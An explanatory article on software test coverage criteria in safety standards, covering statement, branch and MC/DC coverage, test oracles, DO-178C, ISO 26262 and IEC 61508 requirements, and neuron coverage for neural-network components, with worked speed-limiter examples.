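# Test coverage criteria in safety standards: structural coverage, mutation scores and their use for learning-enabled systems

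## What is a coverage criterion, and what is a learned component?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial control systems require developers to test their software and to show that the testing was thorough. A set of tests is adequate if it is thorough enough for its purpose, which is a separate question from whether the tests pass. Developers usually judge adequacy with a coverage criterion, a rule that lists what the tests must exercise. Coverage is the share of that list that the tests did exercise. Engineers developed coverage criteria for programs that people write line by line. Many newer systems also contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data, and researchers disagree about how far these criteria apply to them.

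Almost no program can be tested on every possible input, though doing so would settle the matter. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that tried a billion pairs a second would now finish in about seven months. But 64-bit integers are now ordinary, and testing all 2^128 pairs at the same rate would take some 10^22 years. If a program also keeps a memory of earlier inputs, which a multiplier does not, the tester would have to try sequences of inputs as well.

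Testers therefore work with samples and need a rule for when a sample is good enough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, trace the modern form of the problem to Goodenough and Gerhart, who in the mid-1970s looked for a criterion so strong that passing an adequate test set would prove the program correct. Such a criterion had to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail, and valid if, for every error in the program, at least one satisfying set reveals that error. If the program had an error, at least one satisfying set would fail because the criterion is valid, and all the others would then fail because it is reliable. A single pass therefore proves that the program has no errors. Howden pointed out in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements, and research moved on to criteria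 that developers can compute but that only approximate the ideal. Every criterion in use today is of this kind, so even full coverage does not prove that a program is free of faults.

### Statement and branch coverage

The standard textbook definition is Ammann and Offutt's. As Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, restate it, a coverage criterion is a rule, or a collection of rules, that imposes test requirements on a test set, and it must describe those requirements completely and without ambiguity. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Introduction to Software Testing*, a set of course slides, gives the working form. A test set satisfies the criterion if, for each requirement on the list, at least one test meets it, and

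coverage = requirements met ÷ requirements on the list.

A criterion can serve as a yes-or-no stopping rule or as a measurement between 0 and 1. Setting a threshold, such as 90%, turns the measurement into a stopping rule.

Structural coverage takes its list from the program's code. Consider a speed limiter for a car, which caps the requested speed at 130 km/h on a dry road and 110 km/h on a wet one:

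```
1  def limit(speed, wet):
2      cap = 130
3      if wet:
4          cap = 110
5      return min(speed, cap)
```

For statement coverage, the list contains the statements on lines 2 to 5. A single test with a requested speed of 150 on a wet road executes all four, so statement coverage is 100%. For branch coverage, the list contains the ways execution can continue from each decision point. There are two here, because the condition on line 3 can be true or false. The wet-road test exercises only the true branch, so branch coverage is 50%. Reaching 100% also requires a dry-road test.

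Now suppose that the programmer mistakenly typed either 310 instead of 130 on line 2 or 210 instead of 110 on line 4. The table shows which test sets would reveal each error if the tester compares every result with the correct speed.

| Test set | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Error on line 2 | Error on line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 wet | 100% | 50% | missed | found |
| 150 wet, 150 dry | 100% | 100% | found | found |
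| 100 wet, 100 dry | 100% | 100% | missed | missed |

The first row shows why statement coverage is weak. The wet-road test executes the faulty line 2, but line 4 then overwrites the wrong value. In the last row, every statement and branch has run but neither error is detected, because a request of 100 km/h is below both the correct and the incorrect caps. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) explains more generally that a faulty statement may leave the program's data undamaged for some inputs, or that the damage may never reach the output.

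No structural criterion can require a test for code that was never written. If the specification also called for a lower cap on ice and the programmer forgot it, that case would have no line of code and so no item on the list. *Structural Testing* calls these missing path faults, and recommends choosing tests from the specification first, then using structural coverage to find what those tests left out.

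Stricter structural criteria apply to the individual conditions within the logical expression at a branch. The best known in safety work is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the expression's outcome on its own.

### Properties of a usable measure

Kim and colleagues name three properties that a coverage measure f should have. Adding tests must never lower it, so if test set X is contained in test set Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). The order in which the tests run must not affect the result. The measure also needs a known upper bound, since otherwise a developer cannot tell when to stop testing.

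Statement and branch coverage meet all three conditions almost trivially, because a later test cannot undo the fact that an earlier one executed a line. But it is easy to invent a plausible score that does not meet them all. Kim and colleagues discuss one that rewards a test set for high variance in some internal value. Two tests with values +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with values +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Ignoring any test that would lower the score fixes this, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give a final score of 100 if +10 and −10 come first, and 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first.

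The first property applies only to adding tests to a given set, so a large set can still score lower than a different, smaller one. In *Structural Testing*, one long test of an 18-statement program reaches every statement, while a set of three tests reaches only 17. Order independence applies to the total for the whole set, but the number of new statements each test adds can depend on the order. A test in the same chapter executes 16 of the 18 statements, yet it adds only one new statement if a certain other test runs before it.

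In the axioms that Zhu and Hall proposed for adequacy measures, the empty test set scores 0 and the exhaustive set scores 1. But real programs often contain code that no input can reach, so even exhaustive testing leaves their statement coverage below 100%. Johnson-Matthews notes that detecting such infeasible requirements is undecidable for most criteria. No algorithm can identify all of them, so a developer stuck at 97% may have to check by hand whether the remaining 3% needs more tests or is unreachable.

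### Subsumption

One criterion subsumes another if, for every program, every test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because a test set that takes every branch must pass through every statement. Statement coverage does not subsume branch coverage, as the single wet-road test showed.

Johnson-Matthews calls subsumption a rough but useful approximation of a criterion's ability to reveal faults, but it doesn't guarantee that tests meeting the stronger criterion will find more of them. In the speed limiter example, the one-test set with 50% branch coverage finds the error on line 4, while the two-test set with 100% misses it.

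One might object that the tester in the last row was merely unlucky, and that the stricter criterion must win on average. Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993 that this does not follow either. They treated a criterion as a division of the possible inputs into groups, possibly overlapping, with at least one test required from each. If the tester draws one input at random from each group, and group i contains d_i inputs of which m_i cause a failure, then the chance of finding at least one fault is

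P = 1 − (1 − m_1/d_1)(1 − m_2/d_2) … (1 − m_k/d_k).

For example, suppose a program has only the inputs 0 and 1, and fails on 1. A loose criterion that requires one test from {0, 1} gives P = 1/2. A stricter criterion requires a test from {0}. Any test set that satisfies the stricter criterion also satisfies the loose one, but the stricter criterion gives P = 0 because it selects the input on which the program doesn't fail.

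However, the result depends on how the tester works. Zhu and colleagues report a later proof by Zhu that subsumption does imply fault detection at least as good when testers generate tests without regard to the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. In the tiny case, such a tester draws inputs at random until the criterion is met. Under the loose criterion, one draw is enough and finds the fault half the time. Under the stricter one, the tester continues until a 0 turns up, which takes two draws on average, and the chance of drawing a 1 first, and so finding the fault, is again one half. A stricter criterion is therefore a safer choice for a developer who writes tests from the requirements and measures coverage afterwards than for one who writes tests to raise coverage.

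### Running code and checking its result

The discussion above assumes that the tester knows the correct speed for each input. Coverage tools record which parts of the code ran, regardless of whether anyone checks the output. If the tests of the speed limiter checked only that the result is a positive number, the test set in the middle row of the table would still have full coverage but would miss both errors.

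A test oracle decides whether the output of a test is correct. It may be an expected value, an assertion in the test code, or a second program used as a reference. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) defines two desirable properties of an oracle. An oracle is complete if it passes every correct run, and sound if every run it passes is correct. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ is not complete if it rejects 1.3334 when that is precise enough. An oracle that checks only some of the outputs is not sound, because it can miss a fault in the others. Staats and colleagues hold that oracles are rarely sound in practice. They conclude that comparing two coverage criteria means little unless both are used with the same oracle.

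In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) measured how much covered code goes unchecked in eleven open-source Java projects. For each branch outcome that the projects' own tests covered, they forced the program to take the opposite branch and reran the tests that reached that point. For 18.2% of the covered outcomes, the execution changed but no test failed. Of the 2,609 methods with complete coverage, 33.2% contained at least one such outcome. In one method that builds a text description, the tests covered all eight outcomes, but seven could be reversed without any test failing because the tests checked only that the text existed and how it began.

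These figures overstate the number of weak oracles. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of the unnoticed changes. Eleven needed a different input before any difference could appear, eight altered nothing that mattered to the result, and one was an artefact of the measurement. Only two were visible differences that the tests failed to check. Missing inputs are still a weakness in the tests, which full branch coverage had not revealed.

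The separation is greater when a machine writes both the program and the tests. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models and had language models write tests for them. They sampled test sets that reached the highest available coverage. They counted a fault as triggered if some test made the faulty program's output differ from that of a correct reference program, and as detected if the test's own oracle also flagged the output as wrong. On average, test sets chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage triggered 38.9%, and those chosen for mutation score, the share of small planted faults that the tests catch, triggered 32.2%. All three kinds of test set detected around 1 to 2% of the faults.

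Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger, which lowers the triggering rates but does not explain why so few of the triggered faults were detected. They attribute the low detection rate mainly to wrong oracles. A model that writes assertions from faulty code tends to assert what the code does rather than what it should do.

### Learned components

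A neural network computes its output from its inputs through many simple arithmetic steps. The inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each unit of the network, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In many networks this function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves others unchanged. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, given the inputs 2 and 1, has the total 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and outputs 1; given 2 and 3, its total is −1 and it outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for "pedestrian". The weights are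 set by a training program, not written by hand. The program runs the network on many examples with known answers and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error. Developers keep other examples out of training, as a held-out test set, to measure how often the finished network is wrong.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training data, and a learning-enabled system is one with at least one such part. The rest of the system may be conventional. In an emergency braking system, for example, a network might classify the camera image while handwritten code calculates the stopping distance and operates the brakes. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, distinguishes the trained model from the learning program that developers write to build it and from the software framework on which that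 program runs. The learning program and the framework are ordinary code, so their structural coverage can be measured in the usual way. But a fault in the training data can produce a faulty model even when both are correct.

Oracles are harder to obtain for a learned component. In the held-out test set, the known answers, or labels, serve as the oracle. A new input may have no label, and Zhang and colleagues point out that machine learning systems are often meant to answer questions for which no previous answer exists. A low error rate on the held-out set also does not show that the tests are adequate. If a network classifies 10,000 daytime images almost perfectly, the result is no evidence about its behaviour at night, and the error rate alone does not reveal that night images were missing. In 2017 researchers proposed neuron coverage, the first coverage criterion designed for such networks.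 It measures the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test input.

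## Why do safety standards require structural coverage?

The most direct evidence that software is safe would be a count of its failures under realistic conditions. Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a probability of failure between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a developer would have to test software to confirm such a figure, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

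### Failure rates too low to measure

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli treat its failures as random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably from the outside world. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, then the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

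The product Kp is the failure rate per hour. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, the average wait for the first failure is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Even a failure-free test of that length would be weak evidence, because a program that just misses the target would still pass more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the target, the tester needs about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

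Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli's main example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. A million simulated copies could complete three billion hours in about four months. But the accuracy of the estimate would depend on the simulator, which would have to produce rare situations as often as they occur in the real world, and the test would need a way to check every output.

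Another possibility is to extrapolate from the bugs already found. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing bugs in six stages lowered a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. On the fitted trend, each fix cuts the probability by about three quarters. A flight program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which the trend reaches after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

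A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Without independence, the developer has to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which brings back the original problem.

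The argument has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so this exception does not apply to them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. He accepts that the method is unlikely to be practical in every case, and is therefore unlikely to become an explicit objective in standards. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

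Butler and Finelli saw two options: accept failure rates high enough to measure, or stop trying to establish the rate by experiment. Software standards mostly take the second. They require a set of development and checking activities that becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases, and structural coverage is one of these. The 1993 argument explains why testing from the outside is not enough, but it does not show that structural coverage compensates for the limits of such testing. For the same reasons, nobody could confirm by testing that software developed with full coverage fails only once in a billion hours.

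Developers have to stop testing at some point. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who works for the certification company, explains that the aviation industry needed a limit on testing and agreed on one based on coverage.

### The purpose of coverage in DO-178C

Aircraft developers normally use DO-178C to show regulators that their software is acceptable. A joint committee of the standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, completed it in 2011. A separate safety analysis of the aircraft determines what the software must do and assigns it an assurance level, from A for the most critical software to E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives. Holloway points out in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that if the requirements already contain everything needed for safety,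 software that meets them is safe enough, so DO-178C can concentrate on correctness.

Developers therefore have to show that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Requirements-based tests, which testers write without looking at the code, check the first part. They would catch the forgotten ice cap in the speed limiter example, which structural coverage cannot reveal.

But such tests can all pass even when the program contains an extra function that nobody specified. Structural coverage helps reveal this code, because tests derived only from requirements tend not to execute it. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes the usual analysis as first checking that the tests cover the requirements and then measuring how much of the code those tests exercised.

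DO-178C contains almost no explanation of its rules, but the committee gave some in a companion document, DO-248C, which Holloway quotes. Coverage analysis is meant to evaluate how thorough the requirements-based tests were, provide evidence that developers verified the code structure to the degree required for the software's level, and help demonstrate the absence of unintended functions. It is not a kind of testing. If the requirements-based tests already reach the necessary coverage, the developer does not need to add tests.

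The reasons for choosing a particular criterion at each level are weaker. The committee deemed statement coverage "satisfactory" for level C, and considered decision coverage enough for the greater hazard at level B. Decision coverage requires tests to make each decision come out both true and false, and to run each entry and exit point of the program. For level A, the committee wanted tests to explore all the logic in the code, but judged exhaustive truth tables impractical. It settled on MC/DC after three aircraft programmes had applied a similar method from hardware testing to their software. The recorded reasons are engineering judgement and compromise, and include no measurement of how many faults each criterion finds.

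Holloway considers the evidence for DO-178C as a whole strong, because no one had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error when he wrote. That record cannot show how much of the effect is due to coverage rather than to reviews, planning and the rest of the standard. It also predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Coverage analysis takes the requirements as given, so it offers little protection against a function whose specified behaviour is dangerous.

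Coverage can also miss unintended behaviour that has no code of its own. The speed limiter returns the smaller of the requested speed and the cap, so it returns a request for −20 km/h unchanged. This behaviour isn't in any requirement, yet the tests can execute every statement and branch without exposing it.

### How developers resolve a gap

Suppose that the speed limiter contains two more lines:

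```
1  def limit(speed, wet, service):
2      cap = 130
3      if wet:
4          cap = 110
5      if service:
6          cap = 250
7      return min(speed, cap)
```

The testers write one test for dry roads and one for wet roads, taking each expected result from the requirements. A tool then instruments a copy of the program, which means it adds markers that record what executes, and the testers run the tests on that copy. Developers can get a first estimate of coverage on an ordinary computer, but Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues (2015) note in *Assisted Coverage Closure* that the final evidence must come from the hardware the software will run on.

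In this case both tests pass, but line 6 has not run. An engineer now has to find out why the line exists. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible explanations:

- **Missing test.** The requirements describe a service mode that lets mechanics run the car on rollers, but the testers overlooked it. They add a test whose expected result comes from that requirement.
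- **Missing requirement.** Mechanics need the service mode, but nobody wrote it down. The developers first add the requirement, then write a test from it.
- **Extraneous or dead code.** The lines are left over from development and serve no purpose, so the developers remove them. Otherwise a driver who found a way to switch on service mode could exceed the cap on a public road.
- **Deactivated code.** The lines belong to another version of the car. The developers keep them but establish that nothing can activate them in this one.

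Sources differ on how to treat dead code. Nellis and colleagues hold that developers must remove unspecified features from safety-critical software. Under NASA's looser guidance, a project may be able to leave such code untested if it considers how to prevent accidental execution.

Nellis and colleagues add two complications. The requirement may exist but be too vague to settle what the code should do, in which case someone has to refine it. It may also be that no input can reach the line, because of a programming error or because a code generator produced a branch that can never run. Unreachable code can also be deliberate, as when a programmer adds a check for a corrupted value that should never occur. Testers exercise such a check by injecting the fault.

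Telling these cases apart takes time, so Nellis and colleagues connected a coverage tool to a model checker, a program that systematically searches for inputs that reach a chosen point in the code. For each unexecuted item, the search may find an input that reaches it, which an engineer must then interpret. It may instead prove that no such input exists, which justifies leaving the item uncovered. If the search reaches its limit without an answer, the engineer can try again with a higher limit. After each round of changes, the developers run the tests and measure coverage again, until they have covered or explained every item.

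Coverage measurements can be wrong. Researchers working for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ran a prototype set of checks on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three.

### What each standard requires

The main standards rank software on different scales, whose levels do not correspond exactly. ISO 26262, for cars, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D (most demanding) and covers software in part 6. IEC 61508, for industrial control systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4 (most demanding) and covers software in part 3. NASA classifies software by its use, starting with class A for human-rated space systems, and separately identifies components as safety-critical.

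In the table, HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, and a dash means the standard sets no coverage objective of that kind at that level.

| Standard and level | Functions or entry points | Statements | Branches or decisions | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, level A | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| DO-178C, level B | Required | Required | Required | – |
| DO-178C, level C | – | Required | – | – |
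| DO-178C, level D | – | – | – | – |
| ISO 26262-6, ASIL D | HR | R | HR | HR |
| ISO 26262-6, ASIL C | HR | R | HR | R |
| ISO 26262-6, ASIL B | R | HR | HR | R |
| ISO 26262-6, ASIL A | R | HR | R | R |
| IEC 61508-3, SIL 4 | HR, 100% | HR, 100% | HR, 100% | HR, 100% |
| IEC 61508-3, SIL 3 | HR, 100% | HR, 100% | HR, 100% | R, 100% |
| IEC 61508-3, SIL 2 | HR, 100% | HR, 100% | R, 100% | R, 100% |
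| IEC 61508-3, SIL 1 | HR, 100% | R, 100% | R, 100% | R, 100% |
| NASA, safety-critical components | Required, 100% | Required, 100% | Required, 100% | Required, 100% |
| NASA, other class A | – | 100% suggested | 100% suggested | 100% suggested |
| NASA, other class B | – | 100% suggested | 100% suggested | Agreed by project |
| NASA, other classes C and D | – | Agreed by project | Agreed by project | Agreed by project |

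The DO-178C entries follow Holloway's account. "Required" here means the developer must meet the objective, although DO-178C lets developers propose other ways to do so if the regulator agrees. The definitions apply to every statement or every decision, so the target is effectively 100%, with an explanation for each exception. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) adds that the objectives for MC/DC at level A and decision coverage at level B apply "with independence", meaning someone other than the code's developer must do the checking.

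The ISO 26262 grades here come from Nellis and colleagues, who worked from the first edition of 2011. The software company Qt gives the same grades for branch coverage in its guide, and its page on statement coverage also agrees. Parasoft, another tool vendor, places the criteria for individual software units in clause 9.4.4 of the 2018 edition. Statement coverage drops from highly recommended to recommended at the two most demanding levels because branch coverage, which subsumes it, takes its place. The grades don't specify a percentage, though Nellis and colleagues treat 100% as the aim.

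IEC 61508 sets 100% coverage as the target for every grade of recommendation, as Parasoft's list of its table B.2 shows. Thus "recommended, 100%" at SIL 1 means that full coverage is worth considering but not obligatory. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission, and in practice assessors may treat "highly recommended" as an obligation. The assessment template of The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, states that tests "must" cover all statements from SIL 2, all branches from SIL 3 and all conditions at SIL 4, but it allows a shortfall if the developer records a justifiable reason.

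NASA's rule is the most direct. *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for every safety-critical component, whatever the size of the project, and NASA's technical authorities must approve any exception. NASA defines MC/DC to include entry points and branches, so the other entries in that row follow from this requirement. Under the guidance, a commercial operating system such as VxWorks may fall short of 100%, and projects may rely partly on the vendor's certification if they test the critical functions themselves. For other software, the handbook only suggests percentages, and the rule itself only requires projects to choose, track and report their coverage measurements.

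Some of these documents are close to being replaced. The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508-3 ended in November 2026, but Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, still listed it as in development and the 2010 edition as the published one. None of the ten technical changes in that entry concerns structural coverage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The NASA rules in the table come from NASA (2022), which expires in March 2027 unless the agency extends or replaces it.

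### Tests written to raise the number

A numerical target gives developers a reason to write tests just to execute the remaining code. Tools make this easy. The model checker that Nellis and colleagues used can find an input that reaches line 6 of the speed limiter without information about what the line is for. Running that input would raise coverage without showing whether 250 was the right cap.

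DO-178C forbids developers to reach full coverage by blindly generating test vectors. Nellis and colleagues explain the rule by distinguishing a test vector, which is only a set of inputs, from a test case, which also includes the expected result. A tool can generate vectors from code, but the expected result has to come from the requirements. The standard does not rule out automation, and *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* describes a way to generate tests automatically from requirements written in a formal language.

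The rule also fits the assumption behind Zhu's proof in favour of stricter criteria, that testers use the criterion only to decide when to stop. A team that follows DO-178C roughly meets this assumption at first. But after the first measurement, the testers know which lines remain untested, and they choose the next tests with those lines in mind.

An assessor also can't easily tell whether a late test came from a requirement. Low-level requirements in DO-178C are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code, so a requirement and its code can be nearly the same text. An engineer who finds that no test executes line 6 could write a new requirement that the cap in service mode is 250, add a matching test, and reach full coverage without anyone asking whether the car should have a service mode. At levels A and B, a second person checks the work independently and could ask this,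 but the coverage figure will be the same whether or not they do.

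## What does MC/DC demand, and does high structural coverage find more faults?

Two tests can satisfy decision coverage for a decision with ten conditions, even though most of those conditions may not have affected the result. Testing every combination would remove this doubt but would require 1,024 tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) falls between these two criteria. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) links MC/DC to the need for extensive testing of complex logical expressions in safety-critical software.

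A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator except "not", and a decision is a true-or-false expression with zero or more logical operators. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* explains that MC/DC in DO-178C adds two requirements to decision coverage. The tests must give every condition both values and show that each condition independently affects its decision's outcome.

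### Four tests for three conditions

Suppose the speed limiter has two rain sensors. It lowers the cap if automatic mode is on (A) and at least one sensor reports water (B or C), so the decision is "A and (B or C)". If TTF stands for a test in which A and B are true and C is false, the tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT satisfy MC/DC:

| Condition | Pair of tests | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | TTF and FTF | true, false |
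| B | TTF and TFF | true, false |
| C | TFT and TFF | true, false |

In each pair only one condition changes, and the outcome changes with it. TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs, so three conditions need four tests, while testing every combination would take eight. For ten conditions the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

A weaker rule would require only that every condition and every decision take both values. The tests TTT and FFF meet it, but they would also pass if the programmer had written just "A" or had joined all three conditions with "and". The four MC/DC tests detect both mistakes, because TFF wrongly comes out true with "A" alone and TTF wrongly comes out false with "and" throughout.

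Now suppose the same expression controls a warning light that should come on when automatic mode is on and the sensors disagree. The programmer should have used "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of B and C is true, but wrote "or". All four tests give the same results for both versions. Only TTT reveals the error, because the program turns the light on even though the sensors agree.

A decision with three conditions has eight rows in its truth table, so 256 different tables are possible. Four test results fix four of the rows and leave 16 tables that fit, 15 of them wrong. The same is true of any other four tests, so the benefit of MC/DC depends on which mistakes it rules out. For example, four tests with automatic mode off would all pass even if the decision could never be true.

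### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

Engineers call the form above unique-cause MC/DC, because only one condition changes within each pair. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change too, as long as they cannot affect the outcome. Under masking MC/DC, TTF and FFT would be a valid pair for A, since one of the sensors reports water in each test.

This freedom can reduce the number of tests needed. For the decision "(A or B) and (C or D)", the four tests TFTF, FTFT, FFTF and TFFF satisfy masking MC/DC. They do not satisfy unique-cause MC/DC, because no other test in the set differs from FTFT only in B. The unique-cause form needs at least five tests. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) gives the minimum for N conditions as N + 1 tests for unique-cause and 2√N, rounded up, for masking. For 16 conditions, the minimum is 17 tests for unique-cause and 8 for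 masking. Some decisions need more than the masking minimum, and 16 conditions joined only by "and" need 17 tests under either form.

Unique-cause MC/DC can also be impossible to achieve. If the same variable appears twice in a decision, no test can change one occurrence without changing the other.

Chilenski found that the forms of MC/DC have almost identical probabilities of detecting an error, even though one uses fewer tests, according to *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008). He recommended the masking form, which the GCC compiler has measured since version 14.

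### The same logic in two statements

A programmer could also write the decision with a temporary variable:

```
1  water = B or C
2  result = A and water
```

The program behaves as before, but MC/DC now requires less. The tests only have to show that B and C each affect `water`, not that the effect reaches `result`. The tests FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT therefore satisfy MC/DC on both lines. In FTF and FFT, one sensor sets `water` to true, but automatic mode is off, so the result is false regardless of `water`.

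If line 1 should have said "B and C", these four tests would still all pass. The original four would detect the mistake, because TTF gives the wrong result. The new set happens to include TTT, so it catches the "exclusive or" error that the original set missed.

Some developers had argued that a decision exists only where the program branches, which would have removed both lines from the count. Certification authorities rejected that reading in the position paper CAST-10. MC/DC therefore still applies to both lines, but this does not restore the link between the sensors and the result.

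Rajan and colleagues measured the effect on six avionics systems, each in two equivalent versions. One version split decisions up using many temporary variables, and the other merged most of these into longer decisions. They generated tests that achieved all possible MC/DC on the split version, removed redundant tests, and ran the rest on the merged version. There, the tests missed between 12% and 86% of the achievable MC/DC, and 29.5% on average. In the worst case, part of a cockpit display manager, 23 tests achieved all possible MC/DC on the split version but only 13.6% of what was achievable on the merged one. The set generated for that merged version contained 463 tests.

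Merging also exposed useless logic. In one flight guidance model, tests could achieve 91.2% MC/DC on the split version but at most 41.9% on the merged one, because many conditions could never affect the result. A developer who measured only the split version would have missed this sign of dead code.

These figures measure coverage, not the number of missed faults. A follow-up, *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure* (Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2008), recommends measuring MC/DC on the merged version. This matters especially for developers who generate code from diagrams drawn in tools such as Simulink. Each logical operator in such a diagram is a separate block, so coverage measured on the diagram takes the weakest form.

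Another remedy is to change the criterion. In *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Whalen, Gay and colleagues propose a version of MC/DC in which a condition's effect must travel from its decision to a variable that the test oracle checks. For the two-line program, a change in B or C has to reach `result`, so A must be true in the tests for B and C. The original four tests meet this requirement, but the weaker set does not.

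### A condition that nobody wrote

MC/DC does not require tests for a condition that the programmer left out, and adding observability does not change that. Suppose the limiter should also check whether the driver has overridden it, so the correct decision is "A and (B or C) and not D". If the programmer forgot D, a tester can satisfy MC/DC without ever switching the override on, and all the tests will pass.

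Omissions of this kind occur in real safety software. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues studied ten known faults in the software of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. One fault let the pump start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir, and another made the alarm system miss an alarm condition that arose during its first step. Most came from features the developers forgot or cases the specification left unclear.

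### Coverage after requirements-based tests

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports the closest published test of how aviation uses MC/DC. It studied the program that controlled the orientation of a small scientific satellite, about 6,000 lines of C. Engineers first tested the program against its specification in a simulator and found several errors, including a threshold a thousand times too large. They then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests for the parts not yet covered.

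Much of the uncovered code handled errors, such as a failed sensor or a clock that jumped backwards. Most of the new tests passed, but some exposed faults. When a test supplied a bad magnetometer reading, the program crashed because the error-handling code used an uninitialized pointer. Another test showed that a fault in one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all of them. Discarding the data was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a permanent hardware failure.

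The most instructive error was in a check on the satellite's solar paddles. An old condition tested whether a variable equalled 1, meaning "deployed". Developers had since changed the variable to four bits, one for each paddle, so its value was 15 when all four were deployed. The software therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to rotation. The effect was too small to show up in earlier tests, and the engineers found the error because the coverage measurement showed that the condition had not been both true and false. The analysis also revealed unnecessary functions, which the developers removed.

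The study is stronger evidence for measuring coverage after requirements-based testing than for choosing MC/DC over a simpler criterion. Only 11% of the decisions contained more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. MC/DC alone revealed one problem, which would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have revealed the paddle error. Dupuy and Leveson reply that this was luck, because decision coverage could have missed the error if the decision had used "and" instead of "or".

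In Dupuy and Leveson's satellite study, measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on more requirements-based tests, so it cannot show whether coverage was the best use of those hours. Dupuy and Leveson also stress that it is a single case. Many aviation developers consider the cost of MC/DC exorbitant, according to a survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

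### Tests generated to reach coverage

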